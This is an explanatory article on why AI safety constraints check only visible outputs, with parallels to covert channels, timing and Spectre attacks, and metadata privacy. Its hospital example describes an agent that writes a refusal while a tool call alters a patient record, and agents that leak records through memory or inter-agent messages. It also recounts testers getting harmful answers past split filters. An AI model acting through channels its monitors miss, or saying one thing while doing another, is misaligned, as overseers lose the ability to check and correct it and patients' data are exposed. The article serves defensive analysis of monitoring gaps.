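# Why safety constraints cover a system's visible outputs and leave its side channels unprotected

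## What a safety constraint observes and what it leaves out

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which gives it broad knowledge but no settled rules about how to use it. Most of the rules come later, from further training and from software that developers place around the model. The people who write these rules must also decide which part of the system's behaviour to check. They have mostly chosen the visible output, which is what users and reviewers normally read and what is normally examined in tests. This is chiefly the text of answers, although many models now do much more than answer.

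### Training, refusals and filters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main method for shaping a model's conduct. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The report describes human approval as a flawed proxy for good behaviour. Models trained this way sometimes flatter their users.

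Developers teach models to refuse by giving them examples of harmful requests and rewarding them for turning those requests down, but the resulting behaviour can be brittle. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. The model fully answered the request written in neutral engineering language but refused the one that sounded slightly more like mischief. Its training had centred on the intent a request implied, so a change of phrasing was enough to change the outcome.

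For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a reward that scores the reply. The reward is the product *h* × *s*, where *h* measures how helpful the reply is and *s* measures how well it follows the content policy, both from 0 to 1. A reply that plainly breaks the policy therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a useless reply gets little, however safe it is.

Filters work from outside the main model. They are often smaller models that score what the user types or what the main model writes, and block whatever scores too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

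These methods were developed around chat, where the answer is nearly all that a user gets from a model. An agent is a language model that can also act through other software, usually over several steps. It acts by making tool calls, which are structured instructions such as a database query or a payment. The surrounding program, called scaffolding, carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. Common tools include a memory, a web browser and a computer's whole interface. An agent may make dozens of calls before it writes an answer.

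### A rule applied to an observation

Let *b* be everything a system does during a task, including every word, call, stored file and delay, and let *o(b)* be the part that somebody checks. A safety constraint requires *o(b)* to fall within a permitted set. Compliance guarantees that *o(b)* is in that set but, by itself, guarantees nothing about the rest of *b*. If two behaviours *b*₁ and *b*₂ differ only in their unchecked parts, then *o(b*₁*)* = *o(b*₂*)* and they receive the same verdict, however different their consequences. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) uses the same condition as a definition, under which a class of behaviour is observable only if any two records of events that the monitor cannot tell apart are both inside the class or both outside it.

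In OpenAI's reward, for example, Yuan and colleagues compute both scores from the user's prompt and the model's final response, which together are *o(b)*. Two runs that end in the same response to the same prompt earn the same reward, whatever reasoning or calls came in between.

The qualifier "by itself" is needed because training, unlike filtering, changes the model. A filter only blocks or passes a single output, but a habit the model learns on *o(b)* may spread to the rest of *b*. For example, a model that has learned to refuse in writing may also stop making the call. Experimental results are mixed. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that refusals in chat were a poor guide to the safety of tool calls, while *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that training on written refusals did carry over in a few models.

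Designers can also change *o*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first used one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. Together they covered the whole conversation, but the output filter scored each answer without the question, and testers obtained harmful answers that looked innocent on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single filter that scores the answer in the context of the question. Serious breaches fell from 13 in 695,000 test queries to 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, while computation rose by about 50%. The ratio is uncertain because it rests on only two breaches in the second test. The filters also protected different Claude models in the two tests, though the team doubts that this mattered much. Later versions needed much less computation, partly because they used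 the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, which had not been part of *o(b)* before.

A safety check can be too narrow even when it covers every piece of the text, because judging the question and the answer separately is weaker than judging them together.

### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant on its website that answers visitors' questions, books appointments and has access to the patient database. A man writes that he is a neighbour of a patient, Mrs Lind, and asks why she was admitted. The assistant replies that it cannot share information about patients. A reviewer who reads the exchange marks it as a success, and so does a test that counts refusals.

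Behind that one polite sentence, the system may also have produced the following:

- A database call. Before replying, the model fetched Mrs Lind's record, perhaps to see whether she had listed the neighbour as a contact. The record is now in the text that the model works from.
- A message to another agent. The assistant told the agent that manages visits about the enquiry, and pasted in the record as context.
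- A memory entry. It saved a note of the conversation, diagnosis included, for retrieval the next time somebody mentions Mrs Lind.
- Packets of a certain size. The reply crossed the network in encrypted form, and anyone on the path could record how large the packets were and when they passed.
- A thousand other answers. Over the same month the assistant replied to many people, some of whom asked about the same ward, and every reply passed review.

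*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) audited health-care systems built from several agents. It found a scheduling agent that gave the user a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. An audit of the final output covers only one of the seven channels the paper distinguishes in such systems. The other six are messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, memory, logs and stored files.

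El Yagoubi and colleagues apply a strict standard, under which an agent may pass on only what the task requires. A scheduling agent may have the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis, and a message that includes more than the agent needs counts as a leak even if it never leaves the hospital's own machines. They argue that every needless internal copy gives an attacker another place to take the data from, and that privacy laws in several jurisdictions already limit internal sharing to what is necessary. A hospital may reasonably decide that internal leaks and leaks to outsiders differ in seriousness, but it can't assess either if it reads only the final answer.

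### Escape, action and composition

Information can escape by a route that the constraint does not cover. In the hospital, the diagnosis can escape through the message, the memory entry or, to a much lesser extent, what an eavesdropper can infer from the packets. This causes harm only if someone receives the information, such as an employee with no business in Mrs Lind's file or the next visitor whose question brings up the stored note. The assistant need not intend the leak, and may have copied the record simply because more context tends to help the next agent.

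An unobserved action can cause harm even if nobody learns anything from it. Suppose the neighbour had asked the assistant to redirect Mrs Lind's post to his own address, and the assistant refused in writing while a tool call in the same turn changed the address in her file. The transcript would show only the refusal, even though the file was now wrong. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which treats text and tool calls as distinct kinds of output, notes that people can filter or ignore a harmful text, but a forbidden call may have irreversible effects as soon as it runs. *Before Retrieval Begins* warns users and deployers that a written refusal cannot certify that the model withheld the call.

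Either failure can therefore occur in the same database. When a call reads the record, the data may escape, and the hospital can limit that risk with rules on where the data may go next. A call that alters the record has to be checked before it runs, because there may be no later chance to stop it.

Composition occurs when permitted outputs add up to a result that is not permitted. Suppose the assistant may tell any visitor which ward a patient is on and what each ward does. One answer places Mrs Lind on Ward 6. Another explains that Ward 6 takes only kidney transplant patients. Neither answer breaks a rule, but anyone who has both can infer that Mrs Lind is a kidney transplant patient. Security agencies know this problem well from classified files. According to the *data aggregation* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms, a compilation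 may deserve a higher classification than its parts, or may reveal the identity of people whom the parts left anonymous.

A filter judges each answer *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*₁₀₀₀ separately, but the forbidden property belongs to the whole set. Watching more routes does not help, because the filter was already observing the text. The hospital would need a record that runs across answers, and across askers too if two people can pool what they have heard. The drawback is that the hospital would have to keep a file on everyone who asks questions in order to protect Mrs Lind's privacy.

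### Whether a tool call is a side channel

Security engineers have a settled meaning for "side channel", and most of the hospital's list falls outside it. NIST's glossary defines a channel as a path for transferring information within a system. Its *Side-Channel Attack* entry covers information that leaks from an encryption system through timing, power consumption, or electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. These are by-products of computing that nobody designed as messages. A tool call is much closer to NIST's *overt channel*, a path designed for the authorised transfer of data, because a developer defined the tool, wrote down its parameters and very likely logs each use. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which introduced the term "covert channel" for a route not meant for communication at all, also puts legitimate channels in a separate category. By these definitions,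 the packets are the only side channel in the hospital.

The objection is correct about the strict sense. In an extended sense, a side channel is any route that a given safety constraint does not observe, so the label depends on the constraint. The database call is a side channel for a test that scores only the reply, even though it is a main route for an engineer who reads the call log. An official route may still go unchecked. Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill that a computing service sends. The service's owner is entitled to a copy, and the service could encode a little of the customer's private data in it.

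*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) extends the term "side channel" beyond physical signals to the components around a model, such as filters for training data and outputs. For instance, a filter that stops a model from repeating its training data can reveal which texts were in that data, because an outsider can test what it blocks. The paper compares this to error messages that reveal something about an encrypted text. Its usage still requires an attacker who extracts private information, however, and extending the term to declared routes and to actions goes well beyond that.

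The side-channel analogy is weaker for tool calls. Timing and power leaks are hard to eliminate because every computation takes time and power, but a tool call is structured data that ordinary software can inspect before running it. The hospital could reject the call at the database, whatever the model writes to the neighbour. A missing check is therefore a gap in the design, sometimes an easy one to close, and calling it a side channel may make it sound more exotic than it is. A side channel in the strict sense also involves a secret and someone placed to pick it up, and engineers can try to limit how much information gets through. The changed address in Mrs Lind's file involves no eavesdropper or leaked information. Composition fits the term worst, since a reviewer may have read all thousand answers.

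## Covert and side channels in computer security

Computer scientists encountered the problem of unmonitored channels in the early 1970s, when many people shared one large machine and often ran programs written by others. Lampson described a customer who gives confidential data to such a program, called the service, and wants only the result back. The customer can tell from wrong results that the service has done the job badly, but generally won't notice if it passes the data to the service's owner. Confining the service means making that leak impossible, even if the program was written to leak.

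### Ways out of a confined program

A service can leak data to its owner in several obvious ways. If it has memory, it can store the data and return it the next time its owner calls. It can also write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, write it to a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends, or send it in a message to another program that the owner is running. A subtler way is to encode data in the bill. Requiring a rigid format for the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits but does not eliminate it.

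File locks can also leak information. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. A service with permission only to read the file can send one bit at a time by either holding it open or leaving it closed, and the owner's program reads each bit by trying to write to the file. The service never changes the file. Finally, the service can vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, which changes how fast everything else on the machine runs, and another program can measure the change. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code will get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

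Lampson sorted these routes into storage channels, such as files and locks; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and covert channels, such as the system load. The term "covert channel" has since broadened. In his 1999 retrospective, *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen uses it for both storage channels and timing channels, in which the receiver reads the message from how long something takes.

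Total isolation would confine the service, but it is impractical because the service would have to give up even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can leak information. Lampson proposed two rules instead. Under *masking*, the customer determines everything that the service puts into the legitimate and covert channels. The bill, for example, works like a purchase order, in which the customer computes the price from published terms and the service may decline the job. Under *enforcement*, the supervisor, the part of the operating system that shares out the machine, makes the service's behaviour match what the customer specified, which may require slowing the service down or adding unnecessary disk accesses.

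This works only if somebody lists every channel. Lampson thought the number in a supervisor was surprisingly large, though finite, and doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He based his argument on the examples he could think of, and researchers are still adding to the list. *Sync+Sync* (2024) describes a channel between two programs that share no data. When one program commits a file to permanent storage, it waits significantly longer if the other is doing the same. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson also suggested the easier option of limiting how much information a covert channel can carry.

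### A correct proof and a leaking kernel

Military computers held files at several levels of secrecy, and their designers wanted proof that no information flowed from a higher level to a lower one. The most influential model, by Bell and LaPadula, gives every file a classification and every program a clearance. A program may read a file only if *classification* ≤ *clearance*, and may alter it only if *clearance* ≤ *classification*. The second condition is meant to stop Trojan horses, programs with a hidden malicious function, from copying secret data into an unclassified file.

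Millen had just proved that an experimental kernel, the core of an operating system, satisfied this model. At a meeting at MITRE, an American research organisation, the kernel's designer explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. Millen found this "profoundly disturbing". *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes a similar leak in Multics, a shared operating system of the period. A secret process sends a 1 by taking the last free record on a shared disk, or a 0 by leaving it. An unclassified process reads the bit by checking whether its own request for a record succeeds.

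Millen's proof was correct, but the kernel still leaked information through the number of free records. The secret process wrote only at its own level, and the unclassified process requested space only for itself. Neither broke a rule about files, and the number of free records was not a file. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains that the model controls flow through the objects it represents but does not constrain flow through the machinery that enforces it. In the notation used earlier for safety constraints, *o(b)* consisted of reads and writes to labelled objects. Millen's proof covered only *o(b)*, while the free space belonged to the rest of *b*.

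Adding the count of free space to the model does not remove the leak. If secret processes can change the count, it must be secret, yet an unclassified process has to know whether its request for space succeeded. One remedy is to give each security level its own share. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, shows that the channel in shared memory disappears if the system fixes the allocation in advance or divides the memory by security level. Both options can leave space idle at one level while another runs short.

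Gligor's guide also defines covert channels relative to a policy. The same flow between two programs can be a covert channel if the policy forbids all contact between them, and an authorised one if the policy permits messages in that direction.

### Noninterference

In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer proposed a definition that does not begin from a list of protected objects. It asks whether one party's actions can change anything that another party sees. Rushby models the computer as a machine that starts in state *s*₀ and moves to a new state with each action. Let *α* be a sequence of actions, *run(s*₀*, α)* the state it leads to, and *output(s, a)* the result of performing action *a* in state *s*. Every action belongs to a security domain, *dom(a)*, and the policy says which domains may influence which. The function *purge(α, v)* deletes from *α* every action by a domain that may not influence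 *v*. The system is secure if, for every *α* and *a*,

*output(run(s*₀*, α), a)* = *output(run(s*₀*, purge(α, dom(a))), a)*.

In other words, an observer gets the same answers whether or not the forbidden actions ever took place.

In the disk example, *α* is the secret process taking the last record and *a* is the unclassified process asking for one. The left side of the equation gives "disk full". On the right side, where the secret action is deleted, the request succeeds. The two sides differ, so the system fails noninterference, even if nobody has identified the free space as an object. This makes noninterference stronger than a rule about access. Rushby proves that access rules do guarantee noninterference under further conditions. The disk quota broke one of these, which requires the result of an action to depend only on data that the actor may observe.

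The definition still depends on what the modeller counts as an output. If the outputs include the answers but not the time they take, a machine can satisfy the equation and still leak information through its response times. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) says that timing channels are among those that formal methods tend to miss.

Noninterference is also hard to achieve. Nobody can check every possible sequence of actions, so verifiers use "unwinding theorems", which let them check conditions on single steps instead. The theorems require a description of which parts of the machine's state each domain can see. Millen recalls that analysts who did not find the best description got reports of channels that did not exist.

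Strict noninterference is often not what people want. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. All the messages come from the plaintext side, so the network side must respond to it, which strict noninterference would forbid. But a policy that simply allowed this influence would also let plaintext through. Rushby's solution allows the influence only through the encryption unit and a bypass for message headers, and what those two components do is a separate problem. Information flow control for AI agents also needs approved paths like these.

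Reliable delivery also conflicts with security. A low-level system that sends data to a high-level one needs an acknowledgement to confirm that the data arrived, but the high-level system can leak information by varying when it sends the acknowledgement. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives a payroll example in which an unclassified program holds the hours worked and a secret program computes the pay. Without acknowledgements, the unclassified program might reset the hours even though the pay request never arrived.

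### How fast a leak may run

If some channels will remain, their speed matters. T. H. Van Vleck recalls on the Multics history site Multicians that in about 1976 he assured a colleague, Bob Mullen, that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen had two programs running on a busy Multics machine at MIT. Anything typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X where the receiver had lost its place. Neither program broke the access rules. The sender signaled by reading or not reading certain pages of a public file, and the receiver timed its own reads of those pages, which were faster if the pages were already in memory.

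The US Defense Department gave official figures for covert channel bandwidth in the Orange Book, its criteria for secure computers, first published in 1983. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes more than 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals ran at about that rate. It classes channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommends that the system be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. It tolerates slow channels because techniques that slow a channel often slow legitimate users too.

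Millen pointed out that the most valuable secret on a machine may be a 512-bit encryption key. A channel that carries 1 bit per second leaks the whole key in 8 minutes and 32 seconds. At 1 bit every 10 seconds, the rate below which no record is needed under the guideline, the leak takes about 85 minutes. The limit therefore protects a large archive much better than it protects the archive's encryption key.

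Proctor and Neumann found it hard to believe that many security officers cared about how quickly they lost data rather than whether they lost it. They accepted slow channels in special cases, for example where battlefield information stops being secret before it can get out. Moskowitz and Kang showed that even a capacity of zero does not guarantee safety, because capacity is a long-run average rate. Suppose a channel sends its first bit in 1 clock tick, its second in 2, its third in 4, and so on. After *n* bits, 2ⁿ − 1 ticks have passed, so the rate is *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), which falls to zero as *n* grows. Yet a four-bit message arrives without error in 15 ticks. A 512-bit key would take far too long to send through this channel, but the answer to a yes-or-no question takes one tick. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed judging a channel by the short messages it can carry as well as by its capacity.

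### A key recovered from running times

All these channels have a sender, but a side channel, such as the hospital assistant's encrypted packets, does not need one. A lecture from the University of Texas at Austin gives the example of pizza orders at the Pentagon, which can reveal something to an outsider without anyone inside intending it.

Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), showed how much a by-product such as running time can reveal. Several encryption methods compute *yˣ* mod *n*, the remainder when *yˣ* is divided by *n*, where *x* is the secret key and an eavesdropper can learn *y*. A simple program goes through the bits of *x*, performing one squaring for every bit and an additional multiplication if the bit is 1.

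If the key *x* has four bits and each operation takes one millisecond, then for *x* = 13 (1101 in binary) the program does four squarings and three multiplications and finishes in 7 ms. For *x* = 8 (1000), it does four squarings and one multiplication and finishes in 5 ms. Someone who measures 5 ms knows that the key contains exactly one 1, which leaves four of the sixteen possible keys.

Knowing the number of 1s in a real key still leaves far too many candidates. Kocher's advance was to use the small differences in how long each multiplication takes depending on the numbers involved. An observer who already knows the earlier bits can calculate, for each message, how long the next optional multiplication would take. If the next bit is 1, messages for which that multiplication is slow tend to take longer overall. If it is 0, the multiplication never happens, so the predicted times are unrelated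 to the measured ones. The observer can then use the same set of timings to find the following bit.

The total time is the sum of the times of *w* steps, which are roughly independent and each have variance Var(*t*), plus a measurement error *e*. Subtracting *b* correctly predicted steps leaves a variance of Var(*e*) + (*w* − *b*)Var(*t*) across the messages. A wrongly predicted step adds Var(*t*), so the correct guess is usually the one that leaves less variance. An attacker can also detect an earlier mistake, because later predictions stop reducing the variance.

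Kocher tested his timing attack on a common encryption toolkit running on a 120-MHz Pentium. A full computation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.000235 seconds. With 250 timings, the attack favoured the correct guess in about 88% of trials, against a predicted 84%. Kocher measured accurately on the machine itself, and an attacker with noisier measurements would need more of them.

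Random delays are a weak defence because the number of timings an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, a system that can be broken with 1,000 timings has a natural variation of 10 ms. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the requirement to about 10 million timings, which is more than most attackers could collect but not an adequate margin by cryptographers' standards. Blinding is a better defence. The program multiplies each message by a secret random number before the computation and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows the input and cannot predict the times. This adds little computation, but it is not proven to prevent every timing attack.

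The more direct defense is constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on the secret. The toy program could always do the multiplication and discard the result when the bit is 0, but Kocher warned that the later squarings would still reveal the bit. Compilers and memory caches can also reintroduce timing variations that the programmer removed. Even when the method works, it tends to be slow, because every operation must take as long as the slowest one.

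### When the processor runs something else

Programmers who write constant-time code assume that the processor executes the program as written, but *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that modern processors do not. When a branch depends on a value still being fetched from memory, which can take several hundred clock cycles, the processor predicts which way the program will go and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it restores its registers and discards the work. Designers had assumed that this discarded work did not affect security.

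When a processor runs instructions ahead of a check that then fails, it does not undo all their effects. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before reading it. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will pass. When an invalid request arrives, the processor may read a secret from beyond the end of the list and use it to choose another memory location to load, before the check fails. The processor then restores the program's official state, but the loaded location stays in the cache, a small fast memory, so later reads of it are faster. An attacker can time those reads to work out which location was loaded, and from that the secret.

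Kocher and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on processors from Intel and AMD and on several ARM-based chips used in phones. One of their programs, written in JavaScript, read data from the browser process running it. Existing defences against cache timing covered only the instructions that a program officially executes. Even if a programmer followed every rule of constant-time code, the processor could still run a sequence of instructions that appears nowhere in the program's logic.

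Kocher and colleagues concluded that the cache is not the only route, and that virtually any observable effect of the discarded work could leak information, including how long an arithmetic unit stays busy. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) describes how combining different triggers for speculation with different side channels produces many variants of the attack. Special instructions can halt speculation, but placing them at every branch would slow programs severely, and placing them only in security-critical routines would leave the rest of the program open to exploitation. Kocher and colleagues regarded software fixes as stopgaps. They wanted processor specifications to state what a chip may and may not reveal, so that programmers would have guarantees to rely on.

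### The price of closing a channel

The conflict between security and speed was known long before Spectre. In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), as summarised in Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that advances only with its own activity, but people at terminals also have clocks outside the machine. Lipner thought that closing covert channels might be impossible where programs share physical resources.

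The penalty arises, for example, when security levels share a processor. An efficient system gives one level's unused time to another. A program at a lower level can then tell how busy the higher levels are from how much time it gets, so a Trojan horse at a higher level can signal to it by being busy or idle. Fixed time slots prevent this, but the processor sits idle whenever the level whose turn it is has no work, even if others are waiting. Proctor and Neumann examined compromises between these two schemes and found none that was both practical and secure for general use.

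To avoid covert channels, Proctor and Neumann proposed giving each processor to a single security level and linking the processors through specially designed disk drives and network units. Moskowitz and Kang were more pessimistic and held that designers could never entirely eliminate covert channels from many practical systems. According to Millen, nobody built the disk server that Proctor and Neumann designed, probably because no sponsor wanted to give up the comforting belief that it couldn't be done, so the design remains untested.

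Engineers have mostly limited the channels instead. One system that Millen saw could delay every request to the operating system by a set number of milliseconds. This could slow the leak to any desired rate, but it slowed the machine too. The Pump, which Kang and Moskowitz describe in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, is more efficient. It stands between a low-level and a high-level system, passes messages up and controls the flow of acknowledgements back down. This limits what the high side can signal, while leaving the average delay on the low side unchanged.

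Whether closing covert channels is worthwhile depends on whether anyone uses them. There are good reasons to doubt that anyone does, since an attacker has to plant a Trojan horse that finds the sensitive data, encodes it and sends it to a partner program over a long period without an audit detecting the leak. Bribing a cleared employee may be simpler. But Proctor and Neumann warned against assuming that a channel too hard for developers to remove must also be too hard for an attacker to use. These obstacles also apply less to side channels, since Kocher's timing attack needs no planted program.

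Millen writes that the question of whether real attacks had happened went unanswered for many years because the subject was so sensitive. Then Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, answered "Yes" at a workshop, which Millen calls the "final and complete answer." Millen gives no examples, so Morris's answer is evidence that attacks had happened, but not of how often.

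## Metadata and inference: what rules about content leave out

Privacy law often gives its strongest protection to the content of a communication, meaning the words people speak or write. It gives less to metadata, such as who called whom, when and for how long. This works well if the sensitive facts are in the words. US judges disagreed in the 1970s about whether they are, and researchers have since measured how much people reveal through call records, film ratings and ordinary online comments.

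### The numbers a caller dials

In March 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then made threatening calls to her. The police suspected Michael Lee Smith. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company used a device called a pen register to record the numbers dialled from his home. It recorded a call to McDonough, which helped the police obtain a warrant to search the house.

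Smith argued that the recording was itself a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument in 1967, after government agents listened to a man's calls from a public phone booth. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), however, the majority ruled against Smith. A pen register does not pick up the contents of a call, and the devices of the time did not show whether anybody answered. The majority added that callers know the phone company receives the number and can record it, so Smith had "assumed the risk" that the company would tell the police. This reasoning is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The Court had already applied it to bank records in 1976.

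Justice Stewart objected that the telephone company's equipment also carries the conversation, which the Constitution does protect. If handing something to the company were enough to end protection, callers would lose it for their words too. The argument therefore depends on the distinction between words and numbers. Stewart doubted that this distinction was enough, because a list of the numbers someone has called "easily could reveal the identities of the persons and the places called". Justice Marshall objected that people do not really assume a risk when they have no realistic alternative, and many people could not do without a telephone. He also warned that if privacy depended on known risks, the government could reduce it by announcing that it would open a random sample of letters.

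Congress restored some protection in 1986 by requiring a court order for pen registers. But the applicant only has to certify that the information is relevant to an investigation, a much lower standard than the probable cause needed for a search warrant.

### Location records

The Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained, without a warrant, records of the cell sites that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The records contained no words, but they logged the suspect's approximate location about 101 times a day. The Court treated them differently from dialled numbers because they were far more revealing and because people do not share them voluntarily in any meaningful sense, since modern life is hard to manage without a phone. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and left shorter periods undecided.

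The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a short period of phone location data. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to ask Google which phones had been within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position roughly every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Google first supplied anonymised data on 19 devices, then two hours of movements for nine of them, then three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

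On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled by six votes to three that obtaining this data was a search. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Justice Kagan replied for the majority that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be private, and that police can choose which hours to examine from a complete record. The Court left the lawfulness of the search to the lower court, which must judge whether the warrant was specific enough and had probable cause at each step.

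The ruling's reach is disputed. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) calls it a sharp limit on the third-party doctrine. Some of the majority's language is very broad, including the statement that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". But the holding concerns location, and the Court did not overrule its decisions on dialled numbers and bank records. Justice Alito, dissenting, pointed out that bank records can also reveal visits to a psychiatrist. He asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches, a question the majority did not answer.

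US constitutional law currently protects the content of a call and the location of a phone, but not the list of numbers dialled. *Chatrie* also records a technical change that may matter more to Google's users than the ruling. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer requests like the one in that case.

### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

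Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits both companies and governments from processing certain kinds of personal data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It is hard to decide whether the prohibition also covers data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact.

This question reached the EU's Court of Justice in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required people in publicly funded posts to declare their private interests. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the authorities published these declarations online, including information about the person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner". A reader could usually infer someone's sexual orientation from the partner's name, even though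 no declaration stated it.

Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could be read narrowly to require a more direct link. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected this reading because it would treat some types of sensitive data differently from others and would not fit the regulation as a whole. Publishing data that indirectly disclosed sexual orientation therefore counted as processing sensitive data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court applied similar reasoning to online orders for pharmacy medicines, which are health data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else.

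The American and European courts both consider what data reveal beyond their explicit content. The Supreme Court has extended protection to one class of records because they are unusually revealing, while the European court asks what a reader could deduce from data of any form. The European approach covers inferred facts as well as stated ones, but makes it harder to tell which data the law protects. A surname may suggest ethnic origin, and a regular order of kosher food may suggest religion.

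### What call records reveal

The strength of Stewart's objection depends partly on how much the numbers reveal. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) tested this in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, after the disclosure that the US National Security Agency had been collecting telephone records in bulk. They recruited 823 volunteers, who installed an app that copied the call and text logs from their phones. The logs covered more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, and included the number, time and length of each but none of the words. The app also collected data from the volunteers' Facebook accounts, which the researchers used to check some of their inferences.

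A telephone number does not include a name, so the researchers first tested whether an outsider could find one. An automated search of Facebook, Google Places and Yelp matched about 32% of a random sample of numbers to a person or business. For a smaller sample, the researchers also searched by hand and used an inexpensive public-records service, and they matched about 82%.

The second test was whether the pattern of calls revealed anything private. One volunteer received a long call from a cardiology group, spoke briefly with a medical laboratory, answered short calls from a pharmacy, and called a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Mayer and colleagues inferred that the volunteer had a cardiac arrhythmia and confirmed it from public sources. Any one of these calls could have had another explanation, such as a sick parent, but the four together were much harder to explain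 any other way.

The case shows that such an inference is possible but not how often it succeeds. The researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" and their machine-learning methods relatively rudimentary (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). Volunteers who install a research app may differ from other callers, and the researchers could not check most medical inferences. The figures for finding names are more reliable because they required only a sample of phone numbers and ordinary search tools.

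The study also bears on how much data an agency should be allowed to collect. The government's programme originally followed chains of contacts three steps out from a suspect's number, then cut this to two to reduce the number of people included. Mutchler told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window could reduce that number further. A regulator can set both limits without deciding whether a telephone number is content.

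### Why removing names is not enough

Organisations often protect a dataset by removing names and other obvious identifiers before releasing it. Netflix did this in 2006, when it published about 100 million film ratings by nearly 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It identified each subscriber only by a random number. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that the ratings themselves could identify people.

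Suppose that a colleague has mentioned a few films and roughly when she watched them. The method compares these with every record in the dataset and gives each record a score. A match on film *i* counts with weight

*w*ᵢ = 1 / log *n*ᵢ,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated the film. With natural logarithms, a film that 100,000 people rated has a weight of 0.087, while one that 100 people rated has a weight of 0.217. A match on the obscure film therefore counts two and a half times as much. The score is higher if the ratings and dates are also close.

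The highest score may still belong to the wrong person, so the method subtracts the second-highest score from it, divides by the standard deviation of all the scores, and accepts the match only if the result exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it returns no match. This also protects against errors in what the colleague said, since one wrong film rarely raises a stranger's score far above all the others.

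Eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, were enough to identify 99% of the records in the Netflix dataset, even if the dates were off by up to two weeks. With dates accurate to within three days, two ratings were enough to identify 68%. Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the dataset with the public reviews of about 50 IMDb users and found two very strong matches. Someone who makes such a match learns every film the person rated on Netflix, including those they chose not to review in public.

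The rule covered the name field, but the combination of films could still identify people. Removing more fields would not have solved the problem, because the contest's researchers needed the film data. Other kinds of data have the same problem. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of the US population, and four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

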